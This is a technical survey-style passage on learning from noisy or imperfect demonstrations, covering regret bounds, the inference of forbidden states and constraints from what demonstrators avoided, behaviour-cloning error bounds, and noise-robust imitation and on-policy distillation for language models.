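In the speed example with β = 0, a fast driver's gap is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the expected regret is 1/(k + 1). When β is large, the gap is nearly exponential with mean 1/β, so the smallest of k gaps has a mean of about 1/(kβ). The table gives the expected regret for a new fast driver.

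| Fast drivers observed (k) | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.061 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0063 | 0.0010 |

Regret now falls as skill and the number of demonstrations increase, but it never reaches zero, so a useful guarantee has to include a tolerance. For a 95% chance that the regret is at most 0.05, the learner needs 59 fast drivers at β = 0 and 6 at β = 10. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raises these numbers to 299 and 30.

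With more features, regret falls more slowly as demonstrations are added. Suppose there are two features, each between 0 and 1, and the new task's reward is their sum. The best policy is at the corner (1, 1), and the policies within t of the best value fill a triangle with area t²/2. If demonstrators choose uniformly at random, the expected regret is about 1.25/√k, or 0.13 after 100 demonstrations and 0.013 after 10,000. At a simple corner in d dimensions, where exactly d sides meet, the region within t of the best has a volume proportional to tᵈ. The expected regret is then of order k^(−1/d), so reducing it tenfold takes 10ᵈ times as many demonstrations, or 10,000 times as many with four features.

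*Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric* (Brunel, 2015) gives the same rate for the convex hulls of random points. If the density of the points never falls below some positive level, the hull's average shortfall in any given direction is at most of order k^(−1/d). For uniformly distributed points, no other estimator of the region has a better worst-case rate. Lemma 3 provides this positive lower bound, as long as the density is measured over feature expectations. Lindner and colleagues were therefore right that the expected regret tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate, even though their bound on the number of demonstrations is wrong.

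Increasing the demonstrators' skill often reduces regret more than adding demonstrations. For large β, each demonstrator's gap near a simple corner is a sum of d exponentially distributed amounts with mean 1/β, so doubling β halves the regret whatever the number of features, d. Once there are many demonstrations, doubling their number reduces the regret only by a factor of 2^(1/d). With 20 features, the best of 100 demonstrators who share a goal still loses about half as much as the average one.

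A single skilled demonstrator with the right goal can therefore be enough. The average loss is approximately d/β for large β, as derived in the section on definitions. If the noise is spread evenly over feature expectations, d/β is also an upper limit on the average loss for every β above zero. This limit follows from a theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which *Comparison of Lasserre's measure-based bounds for polynomial optimization* (de Klerk and Laurent, 2017) extends from linear to convex objectives.

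Losing the zero-regret guarantee of Theorem 3 matters less in practice than it may seem, because that guarantee requires the learner to know each demonstrator's feature expectations exactly. If the learner instead estimates them from recordings, Lindner and colleagues guarantee only that the regret is unlikely to exceed a chosen tolerance, even when every demonstrator is exactly optimal. In the example with four corners, their formula then requires 810 demonstrators instead of 349, and many recordings of each.

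### Skill and variety together

So far, all the noisy demonstrators have shared the new task's goal. Suppose instead the new driver is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a slow driver loses 1 for each unit of speed. The table compares the expected regret after ten demonstrations from different groups. In the mixed groups, each demonstrator is also equally likely to be fast or slow.

| Ten demonstrators | Regret for a fast driver | Regret for a slow driver | Average |
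|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal, all fast | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exactly optimal, mixed | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| β = 10, all fast | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| β = 10, mixed | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| β = 0 (random speeds) | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

Learning from ten drivers with no skill gives lower average regret than learning from ten optimal drivers who all like speed, because the unskilled drivers' random choices cover most of the safe speeds. Skilled drivers with mixed goals give even lower regret. Random choices are a much poorer source of variety when there are many features, because the number of demonstrations needed to cover the safe set grows quickly with the number of features.

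Skill and variety can also be separated without assuming any particular kind of noise. Let w be the weights in the new task's reward and wᵢ the weights in demonstrator i's reward. Suppose demonstrator i is safe and has a value gap of at most ε by their own standards. Let D be the largest distance between the feature expectations of two safe policies. Then:

regret ≤ ε + |w − wᵢ| × D

Under a demonstrator's own weights, wᵢ, the best policy for the new task is better than the demonstrator by at most ε. Switching to the new task's weights, w, can increase that advantage by at most |w − wᵢ| × D, so the total is at most ε + |w − wᵢ| × D. This limit holds for every demonstrator, so the learner can use whichever one gives the lowest value. Recruiting people with more varied goals makes it more likely that someone's weights are close to w, but the ε term remains.

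More demonstrations do not always reduce that term. If every fast driver travels at a steady 0.9, the regret for a new fast driver is 0.1 whether there are ten demonstrations or a million. Under Boltzmann noise, the regret keeps shrinking only because the drivers' errors vary and some drivers come very close to the limit by chance.

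## Inferring what is forbidden from what demonstrators avoided

A safe set built from demonstrations covers only what demonstrators did and mixtures of it. Outside it lie legal speeds that nobody chose as well as speeds that break the limit, and the learner can't tell which are which. To separate them it needs evidence about things nobody did. Many methods get this evidence from an argument about avoidance:

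1. The demonstrator wanted more of some reward.
2. Another option would have given the demonstrator more of it.
3. An optimal demonstrator would have taken that option if it had been allowed.

An avoided option can be inferred to be forbidden only if the demonstrator is exactly optimal. Otherwise, a driver who overlooks a legal shortcut produces the same recording as one who obeys a ban on it.

### Working out which cells are forbidden

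Chou and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm. Suppose a driver crosses a row of five cells, A to E. A sideways step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length 1.41. The driver goes from A to B, passes diagonally around C, and continues through D to E, for a total length of 4.83. The straight route has length 4. If the driver wanted the shortest permitted route, the straight one must contain a forbidden cell. The driver visited A, B, D and E, so the forbidden cell is C.

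In realistic problems, the algorithm can't list every trajectory with a lower cost than the demonstration, so it samples them. ("Cost" again means what the driver is trying to minimise.) It starts from one that obeys all the known limits, such as the laws of motion, then repeatedly moves a random distance in a random direction, staying among the lower-cost trajectories that obey those limits. An integer program then looks for maps of forbidden cells with none on any demonstration and at least one on every sampled trajectory. A cell is certainly forbidden if no map meets both conditions when the algorithm assumes that the cell is safe.

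Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible maps.

| Demonstrations | Maps that fit the safe routes | Maps that also fit the inferred violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three maps differ in two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. More demonstrations of this kind would not show which, because no better route passes through only one of them.

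This difficulty is general. To conclude that a particular state is forbidden, the learner needs a trajectory through it that does better than the demonstration on the demonstrator's objective and whose other states are all known to be safe. The state must therefore lie within one step of safe territory, and Chou and colleagues prove that a learner can identify only an outer shell of the forbidden region, one step thick. Even parts of this shell can be impossible to identify. When drivers minimise distance, for example, the learner can't identify cells along a long straight edge, because no shortcut enters just one of them.

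The same logic makes the method fragile. If C was legal and the driver went around it out of habit, the learner marks C as certainly forbidden. In the larger grid, a single legal shortcut that a demonstrator missed would eliminate the true map, since that map has no forbidden cell on the shortcut, and any surviving map would be wrong.

### Allowing for slack

The algorithm can tolerate imperfect demonstrations if the learner knows a slack factor s, where a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + s times the lowest permitted cost. If a demonstration has cost c, the lowest permitted cost is therefore at least c/(1+s), and only trajectories with a cost below that bound are certain to break a constraint. For example, if c = 11 and s = 0.1, the bound is 10. A trajectory with a cost of 9.9 must break a constraint, but one with a cost of 10.5 may be a permitted route that the driver missed.

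This correction can erase most of the evidence. In the row of five cells, s = 0.1 lowers the cut-off from 4.83 to 4.39, and the straight route, at 4, still counts as a violation. If the same obstacle is in the middle of a 20-step trip, the driver's route comes to 20.83 and the straight one to 20, but the cut-off is 18.9, so the learner can conclude nothing. The straight route would count as a violation only if s were below about 0.04. Looking at just the part of the trip near the obstacle doesn't help, because a driver who is allowed to be 10% worse overall could have been worse only there. Short trips that start and end near a suspected constraint are therefore much more informative than long ones.

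In their test with people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues combined the cut-off at 0.9c, where c is the demonstration's cost, with a softer rule. Between 0.9c and c, the assumed probability of a violation fell steadily from 1 to 0, so a trajectory at 0.95c got a probability of one half. These probabilities make sense if the best permitted cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.9c and c. But all the labels from one demonstration depend on the same unknown best cost. If that cost was 0.95c, every trajectory between 0.95c and c could be legal, and sampling more of them would not average out the error.

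The resulting map had the highest error of the paper's experiments. Chou and colleagues expected this, because some labels were bound to be wrong. The course also differed from those in the other tests, so the human errors may not fully explain the higher map error. The softer rule also removes the guarantee that marked cells are forbidden.

### CoCoRL's unsafe set

Lindner and colleagues make a version of the avoidance argument that doesn't require knowing anyone's reward. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of the features, that every demonstrator is exactly optimal, and that no demonstrator is indifferent between all the demonstrations. A policy π is then in the unsafe set if, for some demonstrator i and some positive numbers αⱼ:

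f(π) − f(πᵢ) = the sum of αⱼ (f(πᵢ) − f(πⱼ)) over all other demonstrators j

In other words, π lies beyond demonstrator i in a direction that leads away from the others. Since rewards are linear in the features, the same equation holds for demonstrator i's own values:

Gᵢ(π) − Gᵢ(πᵢ) = the sum of αⱼ (Gᵢ(πᵢ) − Gᵢ(πⱼ))

No bracket on the right is negative, because πⱼ was a safe option that demonstrator i could have chosen. At least one is positive, because demonstrator i is not indifferent. So π would have been better for demonstrator i than πᵢ, and an optimal demonstrator would have chosen it if it were safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that, under these assumptions, no larger set is certain to be unsafe.

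The speed example shows what happens when the demonstrators are safe but not optimal. The speed limit is 1, and one driver travels at 0.9 while another travels at 0.2. Because the faster driver could have gone at 0.2, the learner infers that this driver prefers speed and that anything above 0.9 must be forbidden. By the same reasoning, it infers that anything below 0.2 is forbidden. The learner has classified every possible speed, but it wrongly forbids those from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.9 to 1, which make up 30% of the legal range.

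Adding a third driver at 0.95 makes the assumptions contradict each other, because an exactly optimal driver with a preference about speed could not be at 0.9 while others travel safely at 0.2 and 0.95. Taken literally, the definition then puts every speed in the unsafe set, including the three that the learner has observed. Using only the demonstrations at the ends of the safe range avoids this result, but it also hides the contradiction, which proves that at least one driver was not optimal.

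A known value gap repairs the argument, although this repair is not in the paper. Suppose every demonstrator has a value gap of at most ε and prefers their own policy to each of the other demonstrations by at least m. By the equation above, π is better for demonstrator i than πᵢ by at least m times the sum of the αⱼ. If that exceeds ε, a safe π would contradict the bound on the gap. The learner can therefore mark π as forbidden whenever:

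the sum of the αⱼ > ε/m

If each driver gains or loses 1 for every unit of speed, m is 0.7, the distance between 0.2 and 0.9. The slow driver's gap is 0.2 and the fast driver's is 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the learner marks only speeds above 1.1 as forbidden, which is correct but leaves speeds between 1 and 1.1 undecided. With ε = 0.1, it finds the upper limit exactly but wrongly marks speeds below 0.1 as forbidden, because ε is smaller than the slow driver's gap.

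The repair also requires knowing how much the demonstrators value speed. If a unit of speed is worth only 0.1 to them, m falls to 0.07, and with ε = 0.2 the learner can mark only speeds above 2.9 as forbidden.

### When a false prohibition is harmful

Marking legal behaviour as forbidden often only reduces performance. A new fast driver restricted to 0.9 loses 0.1 and stays safe. A learner that already stays within the inferred safe set loses nothing immediately, because it would not have used the wrongly forbidden speeds anyway, but the mistake may prevent it from ever discovering that they are legal. Lindner and colleagues suggest that policies in neither the safe set nor the forbidden set could be a starting point for active learning, in which the learner chooses what to find out next. In the speed example, every speed has already been classified, so a learner that relied on these classifications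 would never query 0.95.

The mistake can also rule out the safest option, as when the learner forbids standing still because neither driver did it. In CoCoRL's driving simulation, the same mistake would have removed the fallback of stopping before the intersection.

Worse errors occur when marking one place as forbidden leads the learner to treat another as safe. Suppose a learner knows that an obstacle is a circle of radius 1 but not where it is. The real circle reaches from −1 to 1 across the road. A driver passes on the left at −1.3, leaving an unnecessary margin of 0.3. If the learner assumes the driver went as close as permitted, it infers that the circle reaches from −1.3 to 0.7. It then treats the strip from 0.7 to 1 as open road, although that strip is part of the obstacle.

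A preference for simple explanations can have the same effect. Suppose a driver avoids a shortcut through cells X and Y because X is forbidden, and overlooks another shortcut through Y and Z, which are both legal. A learner that chooses the fewest forbidden cells will explain both choices by forbidding Y alone, and may then plan a route through X. The method that marks a cell only if every possible explanation forbids it would not mark Y, because forbidding X and Z also explains the driver's choices. So the guaranteed version of Chou and colleagues' algorithm is more cautious here than versions that choose a single plausible map.

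### Weighing bans by likelihood

Likelihood-based methods replace certainty with degrees of evidence. Scobee and Sastry, who assume Boltzmann noise over safe trajectories, look for the bans that make the recorded behaviour most probable. Suppose that, without a certain ban, the model expects a share q of trips to break it, and none of N recorded trips does. Introducing the ban removes those trips from the model and makes the rest more probable, so the likelihood of the recordings grows by a factor of:

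(1/(1 − q))ᴺ

This factor is above 1 whenever no recorded trip breaks a ban but the model assigns some probability to trips that do. Maximising the likelihood alone would therefore forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry add bans one at a time, starting with the one that raises the likelihood most, and stop when the improvement becomes too small.

Noise can hide a real ban by making avoidance less surprising. Suppose one of two routes is better by 1. Each trip on the worse route multiplies the likelihood of a ban on the better one by 1 + e^β, which is 149 for a skilled driver (β = 5) but only 3.7 for a less skilled one (β = 1). If the learner requires a factor of 20 to infer a ban, one trip by the skilled driver is enough, but the less skilled driver must make three. Bans are much harder to infer in places that drivers would rarely visit anyway. If only 1% of unrestricted trips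 would cross a forbidden field, the learner needs 299 trips that avoid it. And if one driver strays into the field by mistake, the ban becomes impossible under the model because forbidden trajectories have zero probability.

Noise can also lead the learner to infer a ban that doesn't exist. Suppose both routes are legal and the driver's true β is 1, but the learner assumes 5. The driver takes the worse route on 27% of trips. If the first trip is one of them, the learner calculates a factor of 149 in favour of a ban. One later trip on the better route would correct the mistake, but a driver who takes the same route every day never makes one. After ten such days the factor is above 10²¹, so the additional data has made the learner more confident in a false conclusion.

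### Many tasks and a common rule

Demonstrations of different tasks can show that a place is allowed when demonstrations of a single task leave this unclear, because a driver heading somewhere else may pass through it. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* uses this in a procedure that alternates between two steps. First, the learner trains a policy for each task under its current guess at the constraint. Then it revises the guess to penalise its own policies as heavily as possible relative to the demonstrators, averaged over the tasks. The guess comes to forbid rewarding behaviour that demonstrators could have chosen but didn't.

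*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* works out the result of an idealised first round. The best score for a state s is:

log(share of time the learner spends in s / share of time the demonstrators spend in s)

The score is infinite for states that the learner enters but demonstrators never do, and zero for states that both use equally. A legal shortcut that the learner uses half the time and demonstrators use 1% of the time scores 3.9. In practice, the learner has to mark states as forbidden above some finite score, so a legal shortcut that few people know about can be wrongly marked. Adding more tasks helps if the lapses differ between tasks, but not if every driver avoids the same legal back road.

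### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even when this procedure works perfectly, it marks the states from which a collision is unavoidable as well as the obstacle itself. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, so if it is 10 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall. Control engineers call the set of all such states, together with the failures themselves, the backward reachable tube. No safe demonstrator ever enters the tube, so forbidding the wall and forbidding the whole tube lead to the same optimal behaviour. The backward reachable tube paper proves this equivalence, and also that the idealised procedure marks exactly the tube.

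That second proof depends more on which states the demonstrator visits than on whether the demonstrator is optimal. It assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, and the bonus ensures that the demonstrator sometimes visits every state outside the tube. A demonstrator who always took the single best route would leave most safe states unvisited, and the learner would mark them all as forbidden. A clumsy demonstrator who visited every state outside the tube, and never entered it, would let the learner identify the forbidden states correctly. The paper notes that such coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, but that combining many tasks makes it easier.

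The paper's experiments used two simulated vehicles and a circular obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. One vehicle could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. Both the tube and the learned constraint were larger for the less agile vehicle. The learned constraints resembled the tubes that a standard solver computed, with some errors that the paper attributes to having few demonstrations in parts of the space.

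The learned rule depends on the vehicle because the tube does. A constraint learned from lorries with weaker brakes would keep the car further from the wall than necessary. A constraint learned from cars can keep a lorry safe, but only if the lorry's planner looks ahead, because the lorry can satisfy the car's rule when it is already too close to stop. Overcautious driving has a similar effect, because a car whose driver always brakes early looks in the data like one with bad brakes.

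### Placing the limit where the demonstrator stopped

Methods based on the KKT conditions look for a constraint that makes each demonstration locally optimal. If a fast driver travels at 0.9, the conditions hold exactly only if the limit is 0.9. If another fast driver travels at 0.95, no single limit fits both, and the learner has to choose the best compromise. For constraints whose form is known, Zhang and colleagues' method requires every demonstration to obey the limit and enforces complementary slackness exactly. In this example, it would place the limit at 0.95. The estimate equals the speed of the fastest safe driver, so it improves as drivers come closer to the true limit but never exceeds that limit.

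Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with one demonstration each and a learned model of how the robot moves. Three estimates were close. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that may not go back further than position −3.0, the method returned −2.98. For BlockedAnt, a four-legged robot with the same limit, it returned −2.05, an error that Zhang and colleagues link to larger KKT residuals in the demonstration. The method requires the demonstration to satisfy the inferred limit, so the robot must have stayed about 0.95 short of the real one throughout. The estimate is too strict, as it was for the driver at 0.9. The main rival method, ICSDICE, estimated the same limit at −3.99, which would let the robot go almost one unit too far.

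When the form of the constraint is unknown, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network so that the demonstrations roughly satisfy the KKT conditions and alternatives that would have earned more count as violations. To produce the alternatives, the learner takes a 24-step segment of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions in 64 ways and simulates each result. It adds an estimate of later reward to each simulated total and keeps the alternatives that earn more than the demonstrator.

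A lemma justifies treating these alternatives as violations. If an alternative stretch is safe, following it and then continuing as well as possible within the constraints gives a complete safe trajectory, which cannot earn more reward than a globally optimal demonstrator did. An alternative that does earn more must therefore break the constraint. The proof fails if the demonstrator is only locally optimal, which is all that the KKT conditions require. A better safe route may then exist, and the learner will wrongly count it as a violation. The proof also needs an exact simulator and an exact estimate of future reward.

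Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly, so they checked the alternatives against the true constraints. Across five simulated robot tasks, 92% to 100% of the selected alternatives contained a violation. This is encouraging, but they used a separate set of poor demonstrations as the comparison group. Without the violation rate among the rejected alternatives, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the lemma and how much from large random changes that would have broken the constraint anyway.

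With only the alternatives as evidence, the network rejected every recorded step in a test set, in all five tasks. With only the KKT conditions, it was too permissive in four of the five. In the task that limits a four-legged robot's speed, for example, 77% of the steps were safe, but it accepted 99%. With both kinds of evidence, it accepted 68% in that task and less than the true share in all five. So the avoidance argument separates good from bad behaviour fairly well, but it forbids too much unless something else helps set the boundary.

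The combined method performed much better than ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also had data that could include violations. In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured overlap as the area shared by the true and inferred forbidden regions divided by the total area the two cover. The combined method's mean overlap was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. The inferred region was the 15% of positions that each method rated most dangerous, so the score tests how each method ranks positions more than the boundary it would choose. Plans based on the combined method's maps still spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. A planner that had the true map but sometimes cut corners spent up to 6% of its time there.

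Violations fell on all five robot tasks relative to ICSDICE, by between 34.6% (from 83.0 to 54.3 violating steps per 1,000) and 96.8% (from 87.5 to 2.8). When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned approximation, violations in the HalfCheetah task rose from 54.3 to 133.5. They fell to 51.1 when the approximation also had to match how the reward changes with small changes in behaviour.

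### Margins that protect against noise

Some demonstrators keep a margin from a limit because a disturbance could push them past it. Suppose gusts of wind can raise a car's speed by up to 0.1. The optimal choice for a driver who must never exceed 1 is then to aim for 0.9. A learner that knows the strength of the gusts can add the margin back and correctly infer that the limit is 1.

*Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (Chiu, Zhang and Chou, 2025) develops this idea for robots that are subject to disturbances and see their surroundings imperfectly. The demonstrator chooses an intended path and a rule for correcting deviations from it, so that the robot stays safe under the worst disturbance within known bounds. The learner observes many runs of the same plan and compares them, which cancels out the intended path and reveals the correction rule.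 The learner can then recover the path and apply the KKT conditions to the plan instead of to the noisy runs.

For systems with linear dynamics, Chiu and colleagues prove that the learner recovers the plan exactly if the runs are varied enough and the recordings are accurate. Any behaviour it then marks as certainly safe or certainly unsafe is marked correctly. If the recordings contain errors, the error in the recovered plan grows at most in proportion to them. In simulations with 100 runs each, the method located obstacles accurately, while an earlier KKT method designed for noise-free data did not.

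These results cover noise in the world, the sensors and the recording, but they still require the demonstrator's plan to be locally optimal. They would not help with a driver who aims for 0.9 on a calm day out of habit. They also require correct bounds on the disturbances. If gusts add at most 0.05, a careful driver aims for 0.95. If the learner's bound on gusts is 0.1, it will then put the limit at 1.05, above the real limit of 1.

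## Copying a noisy demonstrator

A learner that infers limits from a demonstrator's choices has to assume something about why the demonstrator made them. A learner that only copies does not, but its performance depends directly on whom it copies. Its regret against the best safe policy splits into two parts:

regret = [highest G in F − G(demonstrator)] + [G(demonstrator) − G(learner)]

The learner's regret is the demonstrator's own value gap plus the loss from imperfect copying. In the speed example, where the limit is 1, a learner that copies the driver at 0.9 and ends up at 0.88 has a regret of 0.12, of which 0.1 comes from the driver and 0.02 from the copying. More recordings can remove the 0.02 but not the 0.1.

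### How quickly a copy improves

The logarithmic loss on a recorded action is −log p, where p is the probability the learner's policy assigns to that action. Summed over a run, these losses equal the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions. Minimising the loss therefore selects the candidate policy that makes the recorded runs most probable.

Let Π be the set of candidate policies, |Π| their number, R the largest possible total reward and n the number of recorded runs. If the demonstrator is deterministic and Π contains the demonstrator's policy, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

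G(demonstrator) − G(learner) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

With R = 1, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 1,400 runs to bring the copying loss below 0.1 and 14,000 to bring it below 0.01. The formula does not include the length of the task.

Demonstrators who act at random are harder to copy. Up to constants and logarithms of n, the bound becomes:

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R log(|Π|/δ) / n

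The first term falls only as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. This is because, to copy a driver who brakes at a junction 30% of the time, the learner has to estimate the 30%, and the error in an estimated frequency shrinks as 1/√n. If the driver is deterministic, one recording at the junction shows what the driver does there, so the learner goes wrong only in situations that the recordings missed.

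The variance term σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the expected reward. Each choice of action can change the expected remaining reward, and σ² is the average squared change at each step, summed over all steps. A driver who tosses a coin between two equally good routes adds nothing to σ². A deterministic demonstrator has σ² = 0, which restores the faster rate, and σ² is never larger than R².

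The first term of the bound matters for imperfect demonstrations because errors make a demonstrator random. Suppose a demonstrator errs on 0.1% of steps in a 1,000-step task where a perfect run earns a reward of 1. If each error lowers the reward by 0.01, the variance of the total reward, σ², is about 0.0001. If any error reduces the whole reward to zero, σ² is about 0.23, and the first term is about 48 times as large.

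Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can beat the 1/√n rate in general, even if it can question the demonstrator during training. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) studies a learner that can practice in the environment without seeing rewards. The number of demonstrations it needs still grows in proportion to σ² and to the inverse square of the tolerated loss. Practice helps by making this number depend on how many reward functions the learner has to consider instead of how many policies.

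### Why copying errors need not compound

These bounds replace the classical account, in which copying errors compound. Suppose each step is worth 1, and a cloned policy has a 0.1% chance of an error at each step, after which it earns nothing more. On a 100-step task it loses, on average, about 5 of the 100 available. On a 200-step task it loses about 19 of 200, nearly four times as much, because an error is more likely and more steps remain, on average, when it happens. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that losses can grow in this way, with the square of the task's length.

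That calculation keeps the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. The analysis by Foster and colleagues instead counts the runs in which the learner departs from the demonstrator at any point. Both take the same actions and visit the same states until the first departure, so the share of runs with a departure is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. Training with the logarithmic loss limits this share to an amount that depends on n and |Π| but not on the horizon. Each run with a departure can lose at most R in reward. If each step is worth up to 1, R equals the horizon, so the limit on lost reward grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square.

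The result has two conditions. First, each candidate policy must use one rule, or at least one set of parameters, across all steps. If the learner must learn a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with the horizon, and the quadratic dependence on the horizon returns. Second, the candidates must include the demonstrator's policy. If even the best candidate errs at a fixed rate per step, that error can again be multiplied by the horizon.

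Foster and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Regret did not rise significantly with the horizon for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did rise when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex policy.

The traditional remedy for compounding errors is to let the learner act, then ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each state it reached. DAgger, from 2011, is the best-known such algorithm. Foster and colleagues prove that, under the two conditions above, such questions cannot improve the guarantee in general. Yet interactive methods often beat cloning in practice, particularly for language models. Sriraman and colleagues offer an explanation that starts by changing what the learner is compared with.

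### Competing with the clean expert

The fast driver from the earlier example intends to travel at 1, but the driver's speed is random in 20% of steps. A perfect copy reproduces the random speeds too, so it averages 0.9, as the driver does. A learner that always chooses the most common speed in the recordings travels at 1, because 80% of the recorded speeds are exactly 1 and no other speed recurs. This learner outperforms the driver it learned from, and the second part of its regret is negative.

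The natural comparator here is the clean expert, which is the policy the driver intended to follow. That policy may not be optimal. If the driver had intended to travel at 0.95, a learner that learned that policy exactly would still have a regret of 0.05 against the best safe policy.

Recovering the intention is easy in this example because every step shows it again, but it becomes much harder when an error changes what happens next. Sriraman and colleagues first study a learner that has only recordings but knows both the noise rate η and the distribution of the erroneous actions. For each candidate policy, the learner works out how a demonstrator who intended to follow that policy would behave with this noise. It then chooses the candidate that makes the recordings most probable and follows it without the noise.

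Let Δ be the squared Hellinger distance between the runs that the clean expert would produce and those the learner produces. It is 0 if the two produce every run with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same run. For a deterministic clean expert, the regret is at most 4RΔ. Up to a constant factor, the bound on Δ is:

Δ ≤ (1 + ηκ) × (1 − η)^(−H−2) × log(|Π|/δ) / n

H is the horizon, and κ describes how far the noise can hide the differences between policies. For deterministic policies κ is 1. The middle factor matters most, because it shows how many times more recordings the learner needs on account of the noise:

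| Noise rate (η) | Factor for H = 100 | Factor for H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 24,000 |
| 10% | 46,000 | about 7 × 10⁴⁵ |

Noise is almost harmless while ηH is below 1, when most runs contain very few or no errors. Above 1, the factor grows exponentially, roughly as the reciprocal of the share of noise-free runs.

A matching lower bound shows that a better proof could not remove the exponential growth. The construction is like a road with 100 junctions. Two candidate drivers both go straight on at the first 99 junctions, but at the last junction one turns left and the other turns right. Any wrong turn before the last junction leads onto a motorway with no exits, where the two drivers behave identically. When noise occurs at one of the first 99 junctions, it always causes a wrong turn. When it occurs at the last, it picks left or right with equal probability.

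Without noise, a single recording would be enough to tell the two drivers apart. With 10% noise, only one run in 34,000 reaches the last junction, and the learner needs about 100,000 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing one such run. Sriraman and colleagues prove that any method restricted to recordings needs exponentially many of them in the worst case, even when it knows the noise exactly and has only two candidates to choose between. Filtering out the bad runs would not help, since someone would still have to record enough runs to find a good one.

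This argument depends on the motorway. If a wrong turn delayed the driver by a minute and then led back to the same road, nearly every recording would include the last junction. The lower bound therefore applies to tasks in which an error permanently takes the demonstrator somewhere uninformative. Many real errors are milder. Someone who makes a mistake on the fifth line of a calculation may still work out the sixth line correctly from the wrong figure, and a learner can use that sixth line.

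### Asking about the learner's own states

Suppose the learner drives instead, and the noisy demonstrator says at each junction what they would do there. The learner goes straight on 99 times, reaches the last junction on every run and gets an answer there that is right 95% of the time. The majority of three answers is right 99.3% of the time, so three runs with questions do better than 100,000 recordings. The demonstrator is as noisy as before, but the learner does not have to act on a bad answer, so the errors no longer affect which junctions the learner reaches.

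Sriraman and colleagues prove a general version of this. When they measure disagreement with the noisy demonstrator on states the learner visits, the factor (1 − η)^(−H−2) becomes (1 − η)^(−2). At 10% noise (η = 0.1), the new factor is about 1.23 for any horizon H.

Their algorithm, NAIL, starts by giving every candidate policy equal weight. In each round it runs the weighted mixture of candidates and asks the noisy demonstrator for an action in every state along the way. It then raises the weight of those candidates whose noisy versions would have been likely to give the same answers. At the end it returns the mixture from a round chosen at random. To bring the expected Δ down to a tolerance t, NAIL needs a number of rounds of order:

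H² log|Π| / (t²(1 − η)²)

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps quadruples this number. At 10% noise, the same doubling raises the factor for recordings from 46,000 to about 1.75 billion.

Removing the horizon from the formula entirely takes further assumptions. One is that the noise does not hide the actions that distinguish one policy from another. Suppose the clean expert never brakes at a certain point, a rival candidate brakes there 1% of the time, and the noise causes braking half the time. Seeing the demonstrator brake then gives the learner almost no evidence about which policy is right. The condition, called κ-domination, compares the clean expert with each rival. If either ever takes an action, the noise may produce that action at most κ times as often as the two do combined. Deterministic policies always meet the condition, and Sriraman and colleagues show that no horizon-free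 guarantee is possible without it. Their algorithm for this case needs many rounds, because the number grows with |Π| and not with its logarithm, which is about 14 for a million candidates.

A second algorithm, NAILGUN, works when the noise is unknown, but the clean expert must be deterministic. The user must supply upper bounds α on the noise rate and ρ on the share of the noise that falls on any one action, with α(1 + ρ) < 1. In every state, the intended action then makes up at least 1 − α of the answers and any wrong action at most αρ, so the intended action is always the most common answer. If the noise is spread evenly over ten actions, ρ is 0.1 and the demonstrator can be wrong most of the time, but if the noise always produces the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and the noise rate must stay below one half. Under these conditions, the number of rounds does not depend on the horizon and grows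 only with log|Π|.

None of this contradicts Foster and colleagues' proof that asking the demonstrator questions brings no general advantage. Their setting judges the learner against the demonstrator it observes, errors included, and recordings are enough to meet that standard.

### Two tests with language models

For language models, the interactive approach is called on-policy distillation. A student model writes its own answers, and at each point a teacher model indicates what should come next. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent systems that combine distillation with ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

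Sriraman and colleagues compared cloning with standard on-policy distillation and practical versions of NAIL, each in a forward and a reverse form. In the forward form, the student learns to predict a token (a word fragment or symbol) drawn from the teacher. In the reverse form, the student proposes a token and is scored by the teacher's probability for it. Standard distillation samples the student's answers from its probabilities, whereas NAIL always continues with the student's most probable token. The practical versions of NAIL also do this, but they use ordinary gradient training instead of weights on a list of candidates.

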